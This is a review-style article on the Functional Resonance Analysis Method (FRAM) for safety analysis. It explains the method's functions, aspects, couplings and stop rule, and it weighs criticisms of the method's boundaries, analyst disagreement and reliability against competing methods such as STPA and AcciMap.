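# Criticisms of the Functional Resonance Analysis Method: stopping rules, subjectivity, validation and scale, and their weight for AI components

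## How a FRAM analysis is made

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is a way to describe how people, organisations and machines carry out an activity together, and to study how small, ordinary differences in that work can combine to produce an unexpected result. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel devised it. Analysts use it to investigate accidents, assess risks, and design or revise procedures. They draw the activity as a diagram of linked hexagons. Each hexagon stands for something that has to be done, and the analysts add notes on how its result varies.

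### Origin and uses

Hollnagel began developing FRAM in about 2000 and published the first description in 2004, under the name Functional Resonance Accident Model. *Framing the FRAM* (Patriarca, Di Gravio and colleagues, 2020), a literature review that Hollnagel co-wrote, traces the change of name to the early meetings of the method's users. They concluded there that FRAM was a method rather than a model and could be used for more than accidents, so they kept the acronym but changed the name to Functional Resonance Analysis Method. Hollnagel's 2012 book, *FRAM*, set out the general method in four steps, and *Navigating the FRAM* (Patriarca, 2026) still uses those steps to organize a large collection of newer work.

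The review by Patriarca and colleagues covers literature in English up to August 2019. Aviation was by far the largest field of use, and healthcare and industrial processes also attracted considerable interest. Some studies analyse past events, such as the crash of Alaska Airlines flight 261, surgical material left in a patient's abdomen, and the collision in Arizona between an Uber vehicle and a pedestrian wheeling a bicycle. Others analyse current or planned work, and most of these date from 2016 or later. In ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024), a panel of the UN's civil aviation agency accepts both uses but considers FRAM more effective for systems already in operation than for those that are still only concepts.

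### The ideas behind the method

FRAM starts from the observation that people adjust how they work because instructions never fit a situation exactly and time, information and staff are usually short. In the method's handbook, *A brief Guide on how to use the FRAM*, Hollnagel (2018) calls these adjustments approximate because people make them with limited resources. They are nearly always good enough, but occasionally the same kind of adjustment ends badly. Hollnagel concludes that successes and failures arise in much the same way. On this view, an accident needs no special cause, such as a broken part or a human error.

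On this account, the variation in one piece of work is rarely large enough to do harm alone, but the variations in several pieces may coincide and amplify each other. Hollnagel borrows the word "resonance" from physics, where small pushes at the right frequency can set a structure swinging violently. Functional resonance is the noticeable variation that emerges when the ordinary variability of several functions combines. Its effect can be out of proportion to the variations that produced it, and can be good or bad.

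An analyst who accepts this will first want to know how a job normally goes well, and then ask why it once went wrong. The analyst therefore needs to describe work-as-done, which is work as people carry it out. This often differs from work-as-imagined, which is work as described in procedures or by managers. FRAM can represent either, though Hollnagel intends it mainly for work-as-done. ICAO's panel regards comparing the two as arguably what FRAM does best.

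Hollnagel also calls FRAM a "method-sine-model", a method without a model. In his view, most methods of analysis have a model built in. A fault tree, for example, works downward from an unwanted event to the combinations of component failures that could produce it, so whoever draws one has already assumed that component failures are what matter. A FRAM analyst starts with no list of typical causes, no hierarchy of levels and no fixed sequence, and produces the model through the analysis. The analyst still has to describe everything as functions, normally with the same six features, and interpret the system's behaviour through the ideas of adjustment and resonance. But the method supplies little else, so the content has to come from the people doing the analysis. The FRAM website's *Strengths & Weaknesses* page lists "The FRAM requires imagination" as both a strength and a weakness.

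### Functions, aspects and couplings

Hollnagel teaches the vocabulary using the example of a pot of instant noodles. The instructions on the lid are to tear it half open, pour in boiling water up to the line, close the lid and weigh it down, wait two to three minutes, stir, and eat.

Each of these actions can become a function, which is something that must be done to produce a result. Its name begins with a verb, as in "to pour boiling water until fill mark". A person, an organisation or a piece of technology can perform a function. For example, a hospital's emergency room treats incoming patients, and Hollnagel's examples of technology include a washing machine and an "intelligent" assistant. The symbol for a function is a hexagon because a function has six aspects, one at each corner.

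| Aspect | What it describes | In the noodle example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what the function transforms | Noodles covered with boiling water, which start the wait |
| Output | The result of the function | Tender noodles, the result of waiting |
| Precondition | A state that must hold before the function begins, but does not itself start it | A half-open lid, before pouring |
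| Resource | Something the function needs or consumes while it runs | A clock for the wait, which Hollnagel considers and leaves out |
| Control | Whatever supervises or regulates the function | The filling guidance on the lid, for pouring |
| Time | Duration, deadline or order | Two to three minutes, for the wait |

The analysis team fills in only the aspects it considers relevant and knows enough about. A team that recorded only Inputs and Outputs would produce an ordinary flow chart.

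A coupling exists when the Output of one function is another aspect of a second function. "Lid half open" is the Output of opening the lid and a Precondition of pouring, so opening and pouring are coupled. A free program, the FRAM Model Visualiser, automatically draws a line wherever the same name appears as the Output of one function and as some other aspect of another. It puts a red ring around any aspect that has no match. The red rings mark breaches of a rule. *How to Build a FRAM Model*, a page on the official website, says that aspects "do not appear out of nowhere and do not disappear into nowhere". Every Precondition, Resource or time limit must be the Output of some function, and if that function is not in the model yet, the analyst adds it.

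In this way the noodle model grows from six functions to nine. Four are foreground functions, whose variability is under study. The other five are background functions, which the analyst assumes don't vary during the activity, and the model stops expanding when it reaches them (FRAM's stop rule). The analyst assumes only that they are steady. The instructions on a lid may be poor, but they won't change while the water boils. "To enjoy cup noodles" is a background function for a different reason. The Output of stirring has to go somewhere, but the study is about preparing the noodles, so the analyst doesn't need to model how anyone eats them. These labels depend on the subject of the study, so if it were about how the manufacturer writes its instructions, writing them would become a foreground function.

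The finished model contains all the potential couplings, including some that may never be active on the same occasion. An instantiation contains only those that are active in one scenario. For example, someone who has made these noodles a hundred times will probably not read the lid, so an instantiation of that supper would leave out the couplings from the instructions. Order in time also belongs to the instantiation. The analyst needs a fixed scenario to say which function comes first, and is therefore upstream (it supplies the Output), and which is downstream (it receives it). For an accident, the instantiation covers the event as it happened. For a risk assessment, *A FRAM Glossary* recommends a set of instantiations, each for different conditions or a different moment.

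### The four steps

The analysis begins with identifying the functions and describing their aspects. For a complicated activity, Hollnagel advises starting with four to six main functions and leaving the details until the whole is in view. The team can start with any function, because the rule about unpartnered aspects leads from there to the others. *How to Build a FRAM Model* suggests letting any team member veto a proposed aspect, to keep the team out of the details. The best informants are the people who do the work, preferably interviewed at their workplace. The questions are about routine, such as how they know when to begin and what they do when information is missing or staff are short. Documents and observation fill in the rest, and more than half of the studies that Patriarca and colleagues reviewed drew on three or more kinds of source. The website's *Introduction to FRAM* has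 the team check the model for completeness and consistency at this point. Hollnagel also recommends showing the model to people who know the activity but are not on the team, to see whether it makes sense to them.

In the second step, the team rates the variability of each function's Output. It does not examine the function's inner workings, on the reasoning that variation affects the rest of the activity only if it shows in the Output. An Output may vary because of the function itself (a tired nurse), its surroundings (pressure from colleagues), or variation in what it receives from upstream functions. Hollnagel expects people to vary quickly and widely, and organisations to vary slowly but widely. He treats technology as stable unless there is reason to think otherwise.

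The simple scheme rates an Output on timing and precision. In timing, an Output is too early, on time, too late, or does not come at all. In precision, it is precise, acceptable or imprecise, depending on what the downstream function needs. A precise Output meets that need, and an acceptable one is usable after the receiver makes some adjustment. An imprecise one is incomplete, wrong or ambiguous, so the receiver loses time interpreting or verifying it first. The same Output could therefore be precise for one function and only acceptable for another. The *Glossary* also gives a finer scheme with ten dimensions, including duration, direction, speed and quantity, but Hollnagel suggests starting with the simple one.

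These ratings can describe potential variability, meaning what might happen under different conditions, or actual variability, meaning what the team expects in one specified scenario. The third step, the search for functional resonance, uses actual variability and therefore always works on an instantiation. The analyst follows the couplings from function to function and considers at each one whether the variation from upstream will grow or die away. In the ICAO panel's coffee-making example, a badly placed filter is an imprecise Output that could later cause the filter and powder to fall down together. Usually the person making the coffee checks the filter again and straightens it, which absorbs the variation.

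Resonance proper involves several functions. Suppose the water for the noodles is slightly off the boil, the lid does not quite close, and the cook waits barely two minutes. None of these alone would ordinarily spoil the meal, but together they might leave the noodles hard. In a larger model, Hollnagel suggests looking first at functions with many couplings. His example from a hospital model is "check identity of patient", which has five couplings to upstream functions and three to downstream ones. A high count, read off the diagram, is only a hint, and the analyst must still work out whether the variation is real and what it would do. In the handbook, all of this work is manual and mostly qualitative. Hollnagel says it is mostly qualitative because there is no generally accepted way to express variability in numbers. Researchers have since tried many forms of quantification, but none has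 become a standard part of the method.

The last step is to manage the variability the analysis has found. The team recommends ways to monitor it, to damp it where it could lead to harm, and to strengthen it where it helps. In the noodle example, a kitchen timer would be enough. Hollnagel's handbook says little about this step, which he considers beyond the basics. A substantial share of the studies in the 2020 review stop after the third step.

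### Where the criticisms arise

Discussing how good such an analysis is requires three terms. Reliability is whether a method gives the same result with different analysts (inter-rater reliability) or with the same analyst at another time (intra-rater reliability). Verification is checking that a model is built correctly by the method's own rules, as the Visualiser does with its red rings. Validity is whether a model represents the real system well enough for its purpose, and predictive validity, more narrowly, is whether its predictions come true. Writers on FRAM do not always distinguish these terms. For example, ICAO's panel describes software that checks whether models are correctly built and connected, and calls this "validation", though by these definitions it is verification.

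Critics say that FRAM has no rule for where to stop. This problem arises in the first step, where every new aspect needs a function to supply it and the analyst must decide which functions to treat as steady. The complaint that different analysts build different models applies to the first step, where they choose functions and aspects, and to the second, where they judge how each Output varies. The objection that nobody can validate a FRAM model becomes pressing in the third step, where the analysts go from describing work to saying which variations could combine and with what effect. Later events might confirm or contradict those claims. The criticism about scale also starts with the first step, since each new function can add several couplings, but most of the work comes in the third, when the analyst has to trace those couplings one at a time.

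## Where a FRAM model stops

FRAM requires every aspect to come from some function, so a function that the analyst adds to supply one aspect may need aspects of its own, and those need suppliers too. In the 2018 handbook, Hollnagel concedes that any model could in principle be "expanded forever", because there will always be more details to add. Under Hollnagel's "practical stop rule", the analyst stops at background functions, and the model shows what they supply but not what lies behind them.

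### The rule at work

The noodle model begins with six functions from the instructions on the lid: opening the lid, pouring the water, putting the lid back, weighing it down, waiting, and stirring. Waiting has a time limit of two to three minutes, but none of the six functions supplies it, so Hollnagel adds a seventh, reading the instructions, which has the time limit as an Output. The final version has nine functions, because it combines putting the lid back and weighing it down into one and adds boiling the water, making preparations, and enjoying the noodles.

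Without a stop rule, a FRAM model of making noodles would go on to include whoever wrote the instructions on the lid and tested the cooking time. The instructions count as steady because making noodles is so quick, so the model's boundary depends on how long the activity takes. Hollnagel's examples range from a few minutes, for the noodles, to weeks or months, for a large industrial operation. The number of staff on duty may be steady for an afternoon but not for three months.

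In practice, stability limits the model only upstream, among the functions that supply something to the activity. Downstream, the purpose of the study sets the limit, so the model stops at "to enjoy cup noodles" even though people's enjoyment may vary.

*A FRAM Glossary* gives a slightly different version of the rule and calls it "semi-explicit". Under this version, the analysis should continue until no unexplained variability remains, which the *Glossary* equates with reaching a set of stable functions. But explaining a function's variability doesn't make the function stable. If a nurse works slowly at the end of a night shift because of tiredness, the variation is explained, but the nurse's work is still not stable. An analyst who wants an explanation could stop there, while one who wants stability would go on to ask how the hospital plans its shifts.

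### What the consistency check can find

The handbook and the official website both make strong claims for the rule about unpartnered aspects. Hollnagel writes that the method itself ensures a complete model, wherever the analyst starts. *How to Build a FRAM Model* says the rule ensures that the team will define all the necessary functions, but the same page calls the resulting model "merely a first iteration".

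The check does find real gaps, such as the missing step of reading the instructions in the noodle model. But it only covers aspects that somebody has entered, and Hollnagel lets the team decide which aspects are worth entering. He left the clock out of the noodle model, for example, so no red ring marks it and the model passes, even though a cook without a clock could easily stop waiting too soon.

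An analyst can also remove a red ring by deleting the aspect instead of finding its source. In the extreme case, a bare chain from opening the lid to eating the noodles, with each Output serving as the next function's Input, would pass the check despite having no instructions, time limit or fill line.

Hollnagel calls a model that passes "syntactically complete", which is a fair description, because passing shows that the model has no loose ends but not that it includes everything that matters. *Assessing the reliability and validity of an FRAM model* (Grabbe, Arifagic and Bengler, 2022) recommends a more elaborate companion program, the FRAM Model Interpreter, for verification. The program steps through the model, looks for orphaned functions and for functions that loop back to themselves, and tests whether the links allow an event to develop as intended, but it too works only with what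 the team has entered. Hollnagel relies on the team to find what is missing, and tells them to ask whether they have left out parts of the activity because everybody takes them for granted.

### Deciding that a function is steady

The stop rule requires the analyst to judge that a function is steady before stopping there, but the method does little to support that judgement. The team draws the model in the first step and rates variability only in the second, so it sets the model's boundary before studying the variability that is supposed to determine it.

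To correct a misplaced boundary, Hollnagel tells the team to look for background functions whose Output could vary and to expand the model behind any it finds. This makes the boundary provisional, which is a reasonable reply to the charge of circularity, but he does not say what evidence would settle whether an Output could vary. One of his examples is staff competence, which he says the analyst must generally assume to be stable during a task. That assumption is plausible for a ten-minute procedure but less so for a twelve-hour shift, or for a team whose members change halfway through.

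A steady function may also be the one that matters most. If an instruction is wrong in the same way every day, the stop rule still allows the analyst to leave out its origins. The analyst would have reason to study how the instruction was written only if the investigator's question required it.

The FRAM Model Visualiser adds another difficulty because it automatically classifies functions as background or foreground from what the team has entered, with no information about whether a function is stable. If a function has only Outputs, or only Inputs, the program shades it grey as a background function. Every other function is white and counts as foreground.

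In the noodle model, pouring, closing the lid, waiting and stirring have enough entries to count as foreground functions. Opening the lid has only an Output, so it is a background function. But a person opens the lid, and Hollnagel assumes by default that what people do varies quickly and widely. Someone who tears the lid too far will have trouble closing it over the hot water. Boiling the water is also a background function, although water slightly off the boil was one of the three small variations that could together leave the noodles hard.

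This is harmless in a teaching example, but it can also happen in a serious study. *How to Build a FRAM Model* recommends that teams first enter newly discovered functions as "dummy" functions, without further details, to avoid getting lost in depth. It also says that teams need not describe the variability of background functions, since these by definition do not vary. A function left blank for lack of time therefore looks the same as one the team examined and found steady. Unless someone goes back to it, the team may skip the step that would have revealed its variability. Technology is especially likely to be missed because Hollnagel treats it as stable by default, and a team could leave an AI model in the background for that reason alone.

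### Scope and level of detail

The stop rule does not determine how finely to divide the work, even if the analyst judges stability perfectly. Checking a patient's identity could be one function, or it could be three: reading the wristband, asking for the name, and comparing both with the form. Hollnagel says that there is no single correct level of description and that a model will typically mix several. He says that a foreground function that may vary significantly can be broken into smaller functions, but he does not say when this is necessary or when to stop. He also tells readers whose noodle model developed differently from his not to worry.

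Several researchers who use FRAM see this as a problem. Grabbe and colleagues acknowledge that practical guidance exists, but find "no explicit standard" for how much information an analysis needs to define its objective, scope and granularity. They cite four earlier publications in support, including one of Grabbe's own on automated driving and a 2019 article on hazardous industries by Li, He, Sun and Cao. The 2020 review by Patriarca and colleagues summarises that article's complaint that the choice of functions depends strictly on the analyst's experience and that there is no "fully consistent or explicit stop rule". Hollnagel co-wrote the review, which does not dispute the complaint. The handbook states a rule in plain words, so it seems too harsh to say that no explicit rule exists. The criticism about consistency is harder to answer, because analysts who apply the rule can still reach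 different boundaries.

Li and colleagues combined FRAM with the Accident Causation Analysis and Taxonomy, which generates functions from the parts of a closed control loop. In their case study, the combination identified more constraints and deeper contributing factors than before. This helps with the worry that an analyst has missed something, but it provides no way to tell when the model has enough functions. It also assumes in advance how systems work, which Hollnagel designed FRAM to avoid.

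Other users describe similar trouble. In *Operationalising FRAM in Healthcare*, Sujan, Pickup and colleagues (2022) report confusion at practitioners' meetings about how to apply the method, and conclude that gaps in the guidance could lead to misuse. ICAO's panel warns that even proficient users need time to keep the scale and scope of an analysis consistent. These reports carry some weight because they come from experienced users who want FRAM to succeed, but they don't measure how much scope varies between studies.

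More detail does not always make a study's recommendations easier to apply. One study that Sujan and colleagues discuss concerned patients at risk of deterioration in a 54-bed surgical emergency unit in England. To study everyday work closely, the researchers interviewed 31 people and held two workshops. They suggested, among other things, more opportunities for informal discussion and for learning between departments. Looking back, they accept that critics might find such suggestions too generic to put into practice directly.

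### Remedies from within FRAM

Hollnagel advises analysts to leave the details until later, a principle he calls breadth before depth. He contrasts this with root cause analysis and other methods that examine items one by one before considering how they relate. The advice keeps a team from spending its whole budget on one part of the system, which is especially tempting after an accident, when everyone already suspects a particular part. It sets the order of the work but does not specify how broad the first sketch should be or how far to go afterwards.

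The veto that *How to Build a FRAM Model* suggests is more forceful, since it ends arguments quickly and keeps the early model small. But a member can use it only to keep an aspect out, not to insist on adding one. A blocked aspect leaves no red ring, and any functions that would have supplied it may never come up. If the one person who thinks the clock is trivial vetoes it, the team can restore it in a later round only if someone remembers it.

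Teams that build their models from interviews can use data saturation, a stopping rule from qualitative research. They stop interviewing when new interviews add nothing, for example when three in a row have produced no new function. Unlike the veto or breadth before depth, this rule gives a definite signal to stop, and an outsider can check it against the interview records.

However, the reliability of saturation as a signal depends on whom the team interviews and what it asks. Three ward nurses may add nothing new because none of them sees what happens in the laboratory. People who do the same job also tend to take the same things for granted, so another interview may leave out the same things. And the team must settle on a level of detail before it can count new functions, since reading a patient's wristband could be a separate function or part of checking the patient's identity. Saturation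 can show that the informants have nothing more to add at the chosen level of detail, but not that the level was right.

A more structured approach is to build the model in layers. In *Defining the functional resonance analysis space*, Patriarca, Bergström and Di Gravio (2017) warn that a model of a large system may be hard to build and too complex to be of much benefit. Their framework arranges functions by level of abstraction and by agent, meaning the person or organisation that performs them. In the workshop slides *A Multi-Layer FRAM*, Patriarca, Bergström and colleagues (2017) demonstrate the framework on the film *Shaun of the Dead*. They identify 17 agents and describe the general purpose of each, then define more specific functions for the agents the analysis focuses on.

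Layers make the chosen level of detail visible, so a broad organisational purpose cannot be placed beside a single hand movement without this being noticed. The analyst still has to choose the level of detail and the agents. The slides describe abstraction as a continuum limited by the purpose of the analysis, and the choice of agents as dependent on the system and the focus.

### Starting from an outcome

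If a model's purpose determines where it stops, it helps to state that purpose narrowly. Anvarifar, Voorendt and colleagues (2017) adapted the method to flood defences that also serve other uses in *An application of the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to risk analysis*, another paper that Grabbe and colleagues cite. The designs were for Katwijk, a Dutch coastal town that needed both a new sea defence and more parking. One pair of designs placed a parking garage behind a dike. The other pair had a flood wall with a garage on the land side and a restaurant on the sea side.

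Anvarifar (2017), a thesis that covers the same work, *Towards Flexibility in the Design and Management of Multifunctional Flood Defences*, limits the analysis to one target function, flood protection, and one scenario, an extreme event. The scenario determined which functions to include. For each, Anvarifar asked only whether it could help or harm flood protection, and did not try to rate how much it might vary. Anvarifar reasoned that nobody can consider every imaginable combination of variations in an event that has not happened yet.

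This gives a team a clear reason to leave out functions that have no bearing on the target in the chosen scenario, but the analysis then covers little beyond that target. For example, Anvarifar's analysis does not examine how flood protection affects the garage and the restaurant, though Anvarifar notes that one could also study this. The analysis relied on informal interviews with experts in flood defence design, and Anvarifar calls it more illustrative than precise.

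System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which ICAO's panel also counts among the few hazard analysis methods based on systems thinking, makes a similar restriction part of the procedure. An STPA team first lists the losses it wants to prevent, such as deaths or property damage, and then the hazardous states that could lead to them. It diagrams the controllers and the processes they control, and looks for control actions that could produce one of those hazards. If the only listed loss were a scalded hand, the team would study how someone pours the water and ignore the texture of the noodles.

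The list of losses gives STPA a firmer limit on scope than FRAM has, and anyone can read the list and object to it. The list does not set the level of detail, because the team must still decide how finely to draw the control structure. Adopting such a list wholesale would make FRAM less useful to its users, who want to understand how work normally succeeds and to notice combinations that nobody would have thought to list.

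### What remains of the criticism

FRAM has a stopping rule, contrary to the claim that it has none, and the rule has a rationale. In the noodle model, it keeps a study of supper from becoming a study of food manufacturing. A narrower criticism is still valid, because the rule limits how far the model extends upstream only after the analyst has judged what is steady, and FRAM has no standard for the evidence behind that judgement. FRAM also has no stopping rule for the level of detail, which depends on the study's purpose and the team's judgement. Two careful teams could therefore follow every instruction and draw different boundaries, which is one source of the disagreement between analysts.

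The problem with evidence would be fairly easy to fix. Each function in the Visualiser has a free-text Description field, which Hollnagel recommends for notes on what the team discussed but left out. A team could use it to record why it believes a background function is steady, over what period, and who said so. A reviewer could then tell which functions the team had examined and which it had left blank. The problem with the level of detail is harder to fix this way, because a team can explain why it treated an identity check as one function without showing that three would have been too many.

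## Why different analysts build different models

Two teams that agreed on a model's boundary and level of detail could still build different models, because FRAM leaves most of the later choices to them as well. Hollnagel says the method is meant to represent an activity "in a reliable and systematic manner", using the functions that are necessary and sufficient to account for it, which suggests there is one right set of functions. Yet he leaves the choice of aspects to the team's understanding and experience, and he isn't troubled by readers whose noodle model differs from his own. These positions are compatible if "reliable" means only that every team asks the same questions and fills in the same kind of diagram. Reliability usually also requires the teams to reach the same result.

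### The judgements FRAM leaves open

Analysts first have to choose which functions to include. In Hollnagel's noodle example, the waiting time comes from reading the instructions, but he says it could also come from writing them earlier. An analyst who chose writing would include the manufacturer but not the reader, and would have no function in which to record that the cook had misread the instructions. HSSIB, which investigates patient safety in England, treats such choices as a matter of skill. Its investigators add functions and aspects that are relevant to the incident, and have to recognise when they have enough.

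The people an analyst talks to may also disagree. Sujan and colleagues describe a study of how surgical departments in Australia and the Netherlands manage patients' blood-thinning drugs before heart and chest operations. One professional group felt responsible for a task, but others reported that the group often omitted it and somebody else did it. Two analysts who interviewed different sides would get different accounts of who does the task.

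After identifying the functions, the team has to sort what each one needs into aspects. McMillan (2026), in *Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements*, studied how staff at a British veterinary hospital give drugs by infusion. McMillan, who worked alone and had no formal training in FRAM, found that the difference between a Precondition and a Resource could seem "somewhat semantic". One of the study's examples of a Precondition is an accurate bodyweight, which staff need before they can calculate a dose. But Hollnagel counts information among the possible Resources, and staff use the weight during the calculation, so it could just as well be a Resource. It could even be an Input, because the calculation transforms it.

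Hollnagel considers the choice between Input and Precondition "not necessarily critical", provided that the item is somewhere in the model. This is reasonable for someone reading the diagram, since the line joins the same two functions either way. The label matters more when an analyst follows a scenario through the model, because Hollnagel also says that a foreground function without an Input never happens. If a dog's bodyweight is the Input and nobody has weighed the dog, strictly speaking nobody calculates a dose. If the bodyweight is a Resource, a vet may calculate a dose from a guess, which is more dangerous and something a safety analyst would want to notice.

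Other choices determine whether a fact appears in the diagram. Hollnagel lists the expectations of managers and colleagues as a possible Control, which would need a function to supply it. He also lists peer pressure and unspoken norms among the external causes of human variability, which go only into the notes on a function. An analyst following the handbook could therefore draw the pressure to hurry as a coupling or leave it in the notes. McMillan drew scarce equipment, such as computers and printers, as grey boxes outside the hexagons, although the usual rule would call for functions to supply it.

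Time causes similar trouble. Hollnagel accepts that an analyst could also interpret it as a Control, a Resource or a Precondition. In *Building a functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) in healthcare*, Luijcks, Bazuin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 68 studies and found that Time was the least used aspect in the studies' diagrams. Several studies that left it out still concluded that time played a large part in the work.

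Rating variability leaves even more room for judgement. The simple scheme has four categories for timing and three for precision, which gives 12 possible ratings for each Output. Hollnagel defines the categories in words but doesn't say how an analyst should decide, for example, how many minutes make a blood sample too late. Because precision is relative to the downstream function, two analysts who have drawn different downstream functions may rate the same Output differently without either making a mistake.

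Analysts also mean different things by the variability they are rating. Luijcks and colleagues found 39 studies that mentioned the variability of Outputs or couplings. In 13, variability meant variation within a function that affects other functions, and in 10 it meant variation within a function with no mention of its effects. Four used the word for differences in what the people involved did, and the remaining 12 used eight other interpretations. This disagreement is easier to remedy than the others because Hollnagel's handbook defines variability in terms of a function's Output and its sources.

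### How disagreements compound

Modest differences between analysts can add up. In an invented example, two analysts study the same hospital procedure. One lists 10 functions, the other lists 12, and 8 appear on both lists. Together they have named 10 + 12 − 8 = 14 functions, so the overlap is 8/14, or 57%. They then draw 15 and 18 couplings, of which 9 match. Together they have drawn 24 different couplings, so the overlap falls to 9/24, or 38%.

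Agreement falls because a coupling can match only if both analysts have included both of the functions it joins. Suppose 4 of the first analyst's 15 couplings involve a function missing from the second analyst's longer list, and 7 of the second analyst's 18 involve a function missing from the first's shorter list. That leaves each analyst with 11 couplings that could match. Even if all 11 did, the overlap would be only 11 of 22 distinct couplings, or 50%. If two of the 11 on each side also differ, the overlap falls to 9 of 24, or 38%.

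The two analysts agree even less on whole chains of couplings, which the search for functional resonance depends on. Nine of the first analyst's 15 couplings, or 60%, also appear in the other model. If the matches fell at random, a chain of three couplings from the first model would have a 0.6³, or about 22%, chance of appearing complete in the second. Both analysts also have to rate the Output that each coupling carries. If they agree on three ratings out of four, the chance that they share both the chain and all its ratings is 0.6³ × 0.75³, or about 9%. The matches would probably cluster around the functions that both analysts listed, which would raise these figures. Even so, analysts are more likely to disagree about resonance, the main reason for doing the analysis, than about the list of functions.

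Such percentages can also exaggerate the disagreement between analysts. If one analyst draws an identity check as a single function and the other draws it as three, a strict count gives four functions and no overlap, although both have described the same work. Deciding which functions are equivalent before counting them is another judgement. Some differences between models also don't affect the resulting advice. For example, two quite different models of preparing noodles might both lead analysts to recommend a kitchen timer.

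### Evidence on FRAM itself

Ross and colleagues (2018) used FRAM to study how dental practices in Scotland apply fluoride varnish to children's teeth. They interviewed 43 dentists, nurses and policy leads, and also used surveys, routine data and a workshop. According to Sujan and colleagues, whose co-authors include Ross, two researchers independently assigned pieces of this material to functions in the model. The two researchers agreed 84% of the time, which is the most encouraging figure for agreement between analysts, and settled the remaining cases by discussion.

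Simple agreement of this kind includes chance matches. Cohen's kappa is a common way to correct for them. It is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. The dental model had 33 functions. If the coders had used them all equally often, they would have agreed by chance in one case out of 33, and kappa would be about 0.835. If they had assigned 40% of the material to each of two functions, kappa would still be about 0.76. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain much of the agreement.

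A more serious limit is that both researchers worked with the same model, so neither could produce a different list of functions or divide the work more finely than the other. Two analysts who start from nothing must choose the functions themselves. The figure also covers only the coding of functions, not couplings or ratings. It does show that people can apply an existing FRAM model consistently, which is useful for a team adding new interviews to one.

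Grabbe and colleagues expect independently built models to fare much worse. They think two models of the same work are unlikely to match, whether two users build them or one user builds both on separate occasions. They conclude that the usual test-retest check, which compares the results of repeated analyses, "seems inappropriate" for FRAM, particularly for large models. They say nobody can prove a FRAM model's reliability, though analysts can increase it.

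This reasoning is only partly convincing. Predicting that models will not match is a reason to measure the mismatch, and it would be odd to skip a test because the method would probably fail it. Grabbe and colleagues also accept the standard view that a method has to be reliable to be valid, so they cannot treat reliability as optional. Their practical objections are stronger. A strict comparison of diagrams with hundreds of functions would penalise harmless differences in wording and detail, and independent teams would usually have talked to different people. A researcher could reduce both problems by giving every analyst the same small set of interviews and agreeing beforehand how to match functions.

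The published reviews do not report a study comparing FRAM models that several analysts built independently. Writing in 2022, Grabbe and colleagues found no formal testing of FRAM's reliability. The review by Luijcks and colleagues covers healthcare studies up to December 2025. Of its 68 studies, 18 reported that at least two authors had analysed the data independently. Fourteen described reaching consensus, and one mentioned assessing agreement between coders. Reaching consensus produces a single model and usually leaves no record of how much the authors' initial analyses differed. A comparison may exist outside these reviews, but until one is found, nobody can quantify how much FRAM analysts disagree.

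### Whether other methods do better

Disagreement between analysts would be a stronger criticism of FRAM if competing methods avoided it. The most detailed evidence comes from *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), which compares three methods for explaining accidents. In AcciMap, the analyst places contributing factors on levels, from the equipment up to government, and draws links between them. In STAMP-CAST, which is related to STPA but used after an accident, the analyst looks for failures of control and feedback. In AcciNet, the analyst assigns factors to tasks in a network and classifies them.

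Thirty people who worked in safety or human factors trained in all three methods and practised on the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*. They then had an hour per method, under exam conditions, to analyse the Uber collision in Arizona. Four weeks later they repeated the analyses. To measure differences between people, the researchers compared the second-round analyses of 10 experienced participants, each against the other nine.

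One of their measures was the hit rate, H/(H + M), where H is the number of items in both analyses and M is the number in the second but not the first. They regarded a rate above 0.8 as acceptable. The hit rate does not count items in only the first analysis or items in neither. For overall reliability, the researchers therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which counts all four cases and runs from −1 to +1 (perfect agreement). The table gives the hit rates for each task.

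| Task | Same analyst after four weeks (mean) | Different analysts (median) |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap: placing factors | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| AcciMap: drawing links | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| STAMP-CAST: assigning factors | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| STAMP-CAST: classifying factors | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| AcciNet: assigning factors | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| AcciNet: classifying factors | 0.56 | 0.44 |

No task reached a hit rate of 0.8. With both tasks combined, the median hit rate between analysts was 0.57 for STAMP-CAST and 0.42 for each of the other two methods. On the overall coefficient, all three methods showed a weak to moderate positive correlation. STAMP-CAST scored significantly higher than the other two when the researchers compared different analysts, but not when they compared repeat analyses by the same analyst. In AcciMap, agreement dropped from placing factors to drawing links, much as it dropped from functions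 to couplings in the invented example, although the measures differ. This drop is especially relevant to FRAM because so much of the analysis depends on links.

These participants had an easier task than a FRAM team would, because the researchers gave them the contributory factors, a ready-made control structure for STAMP-CAST and a task network for AcciNet. A FRAM analyst has to find the equivalent material first. But the participants had only an hour, and most had little experience with the methods. A team with several weeks and access to the people involved might agree more closely.

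The lead of STAMP-CAST also calls for caution, because part of it may come from the materials. Its users had 17 factors to assign and did not have to draw any links. AcciMap users had 37 factors, with 666 possible pairs to link, so they had much more room to differ. The result would still suggest that analysts agree more when somebody has fixed the structure for them. FRAM has no built-in structure, which Hollnagel regards as a strength, but this probably makes analysts agree less.

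The 2023 paper also summarises two smaller comparisons. Goncalves Filho, Jun and Waterson (2019) compared four independent analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry *Sewol* and found that the analysts' causal factors overlapped by 65% for STAMP-CAST and 38% for AcciMap. Igene, Johnson and Long (2022) had three teams apply AcciMap to a healthcare case, and the teams drew 15, 31 and 21 links. They agreed more about factors close to the physical work than about organisational ones. If the same holds for FRAM, models of a single task should vary less than models that extend to management.

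The evidence is no better for predicting risks, which is closer to FRAM's use on planned or current work. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (2022) reports a test of STPA and two network-based methods, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS. Three groups of participants applied the methods on two occasions, and the researchers compared their results over time and against a reference standard. Reliability and validity were weak to moderate for all three methods. STPA identified the most risks, but the differences between the methods were not statistically significant. The reliability test measured consistency over time, so it does not show how closely different STPA analysts would agree.

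McCormack, Read and colleagues (2023) compared FRAM with three other methods in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*. Four analysts each applied one method (FRAM, STPA, EAST-BL or Net-HARMS) to the same hypothetical workplace, and the researchers scored the results against a benchmark analysis. STPA had the highest hit rate and the best overall score. With only one analyst per method, the result could reflect the analyst as much as the method, an uncertainty that a reliability study would need to remove.

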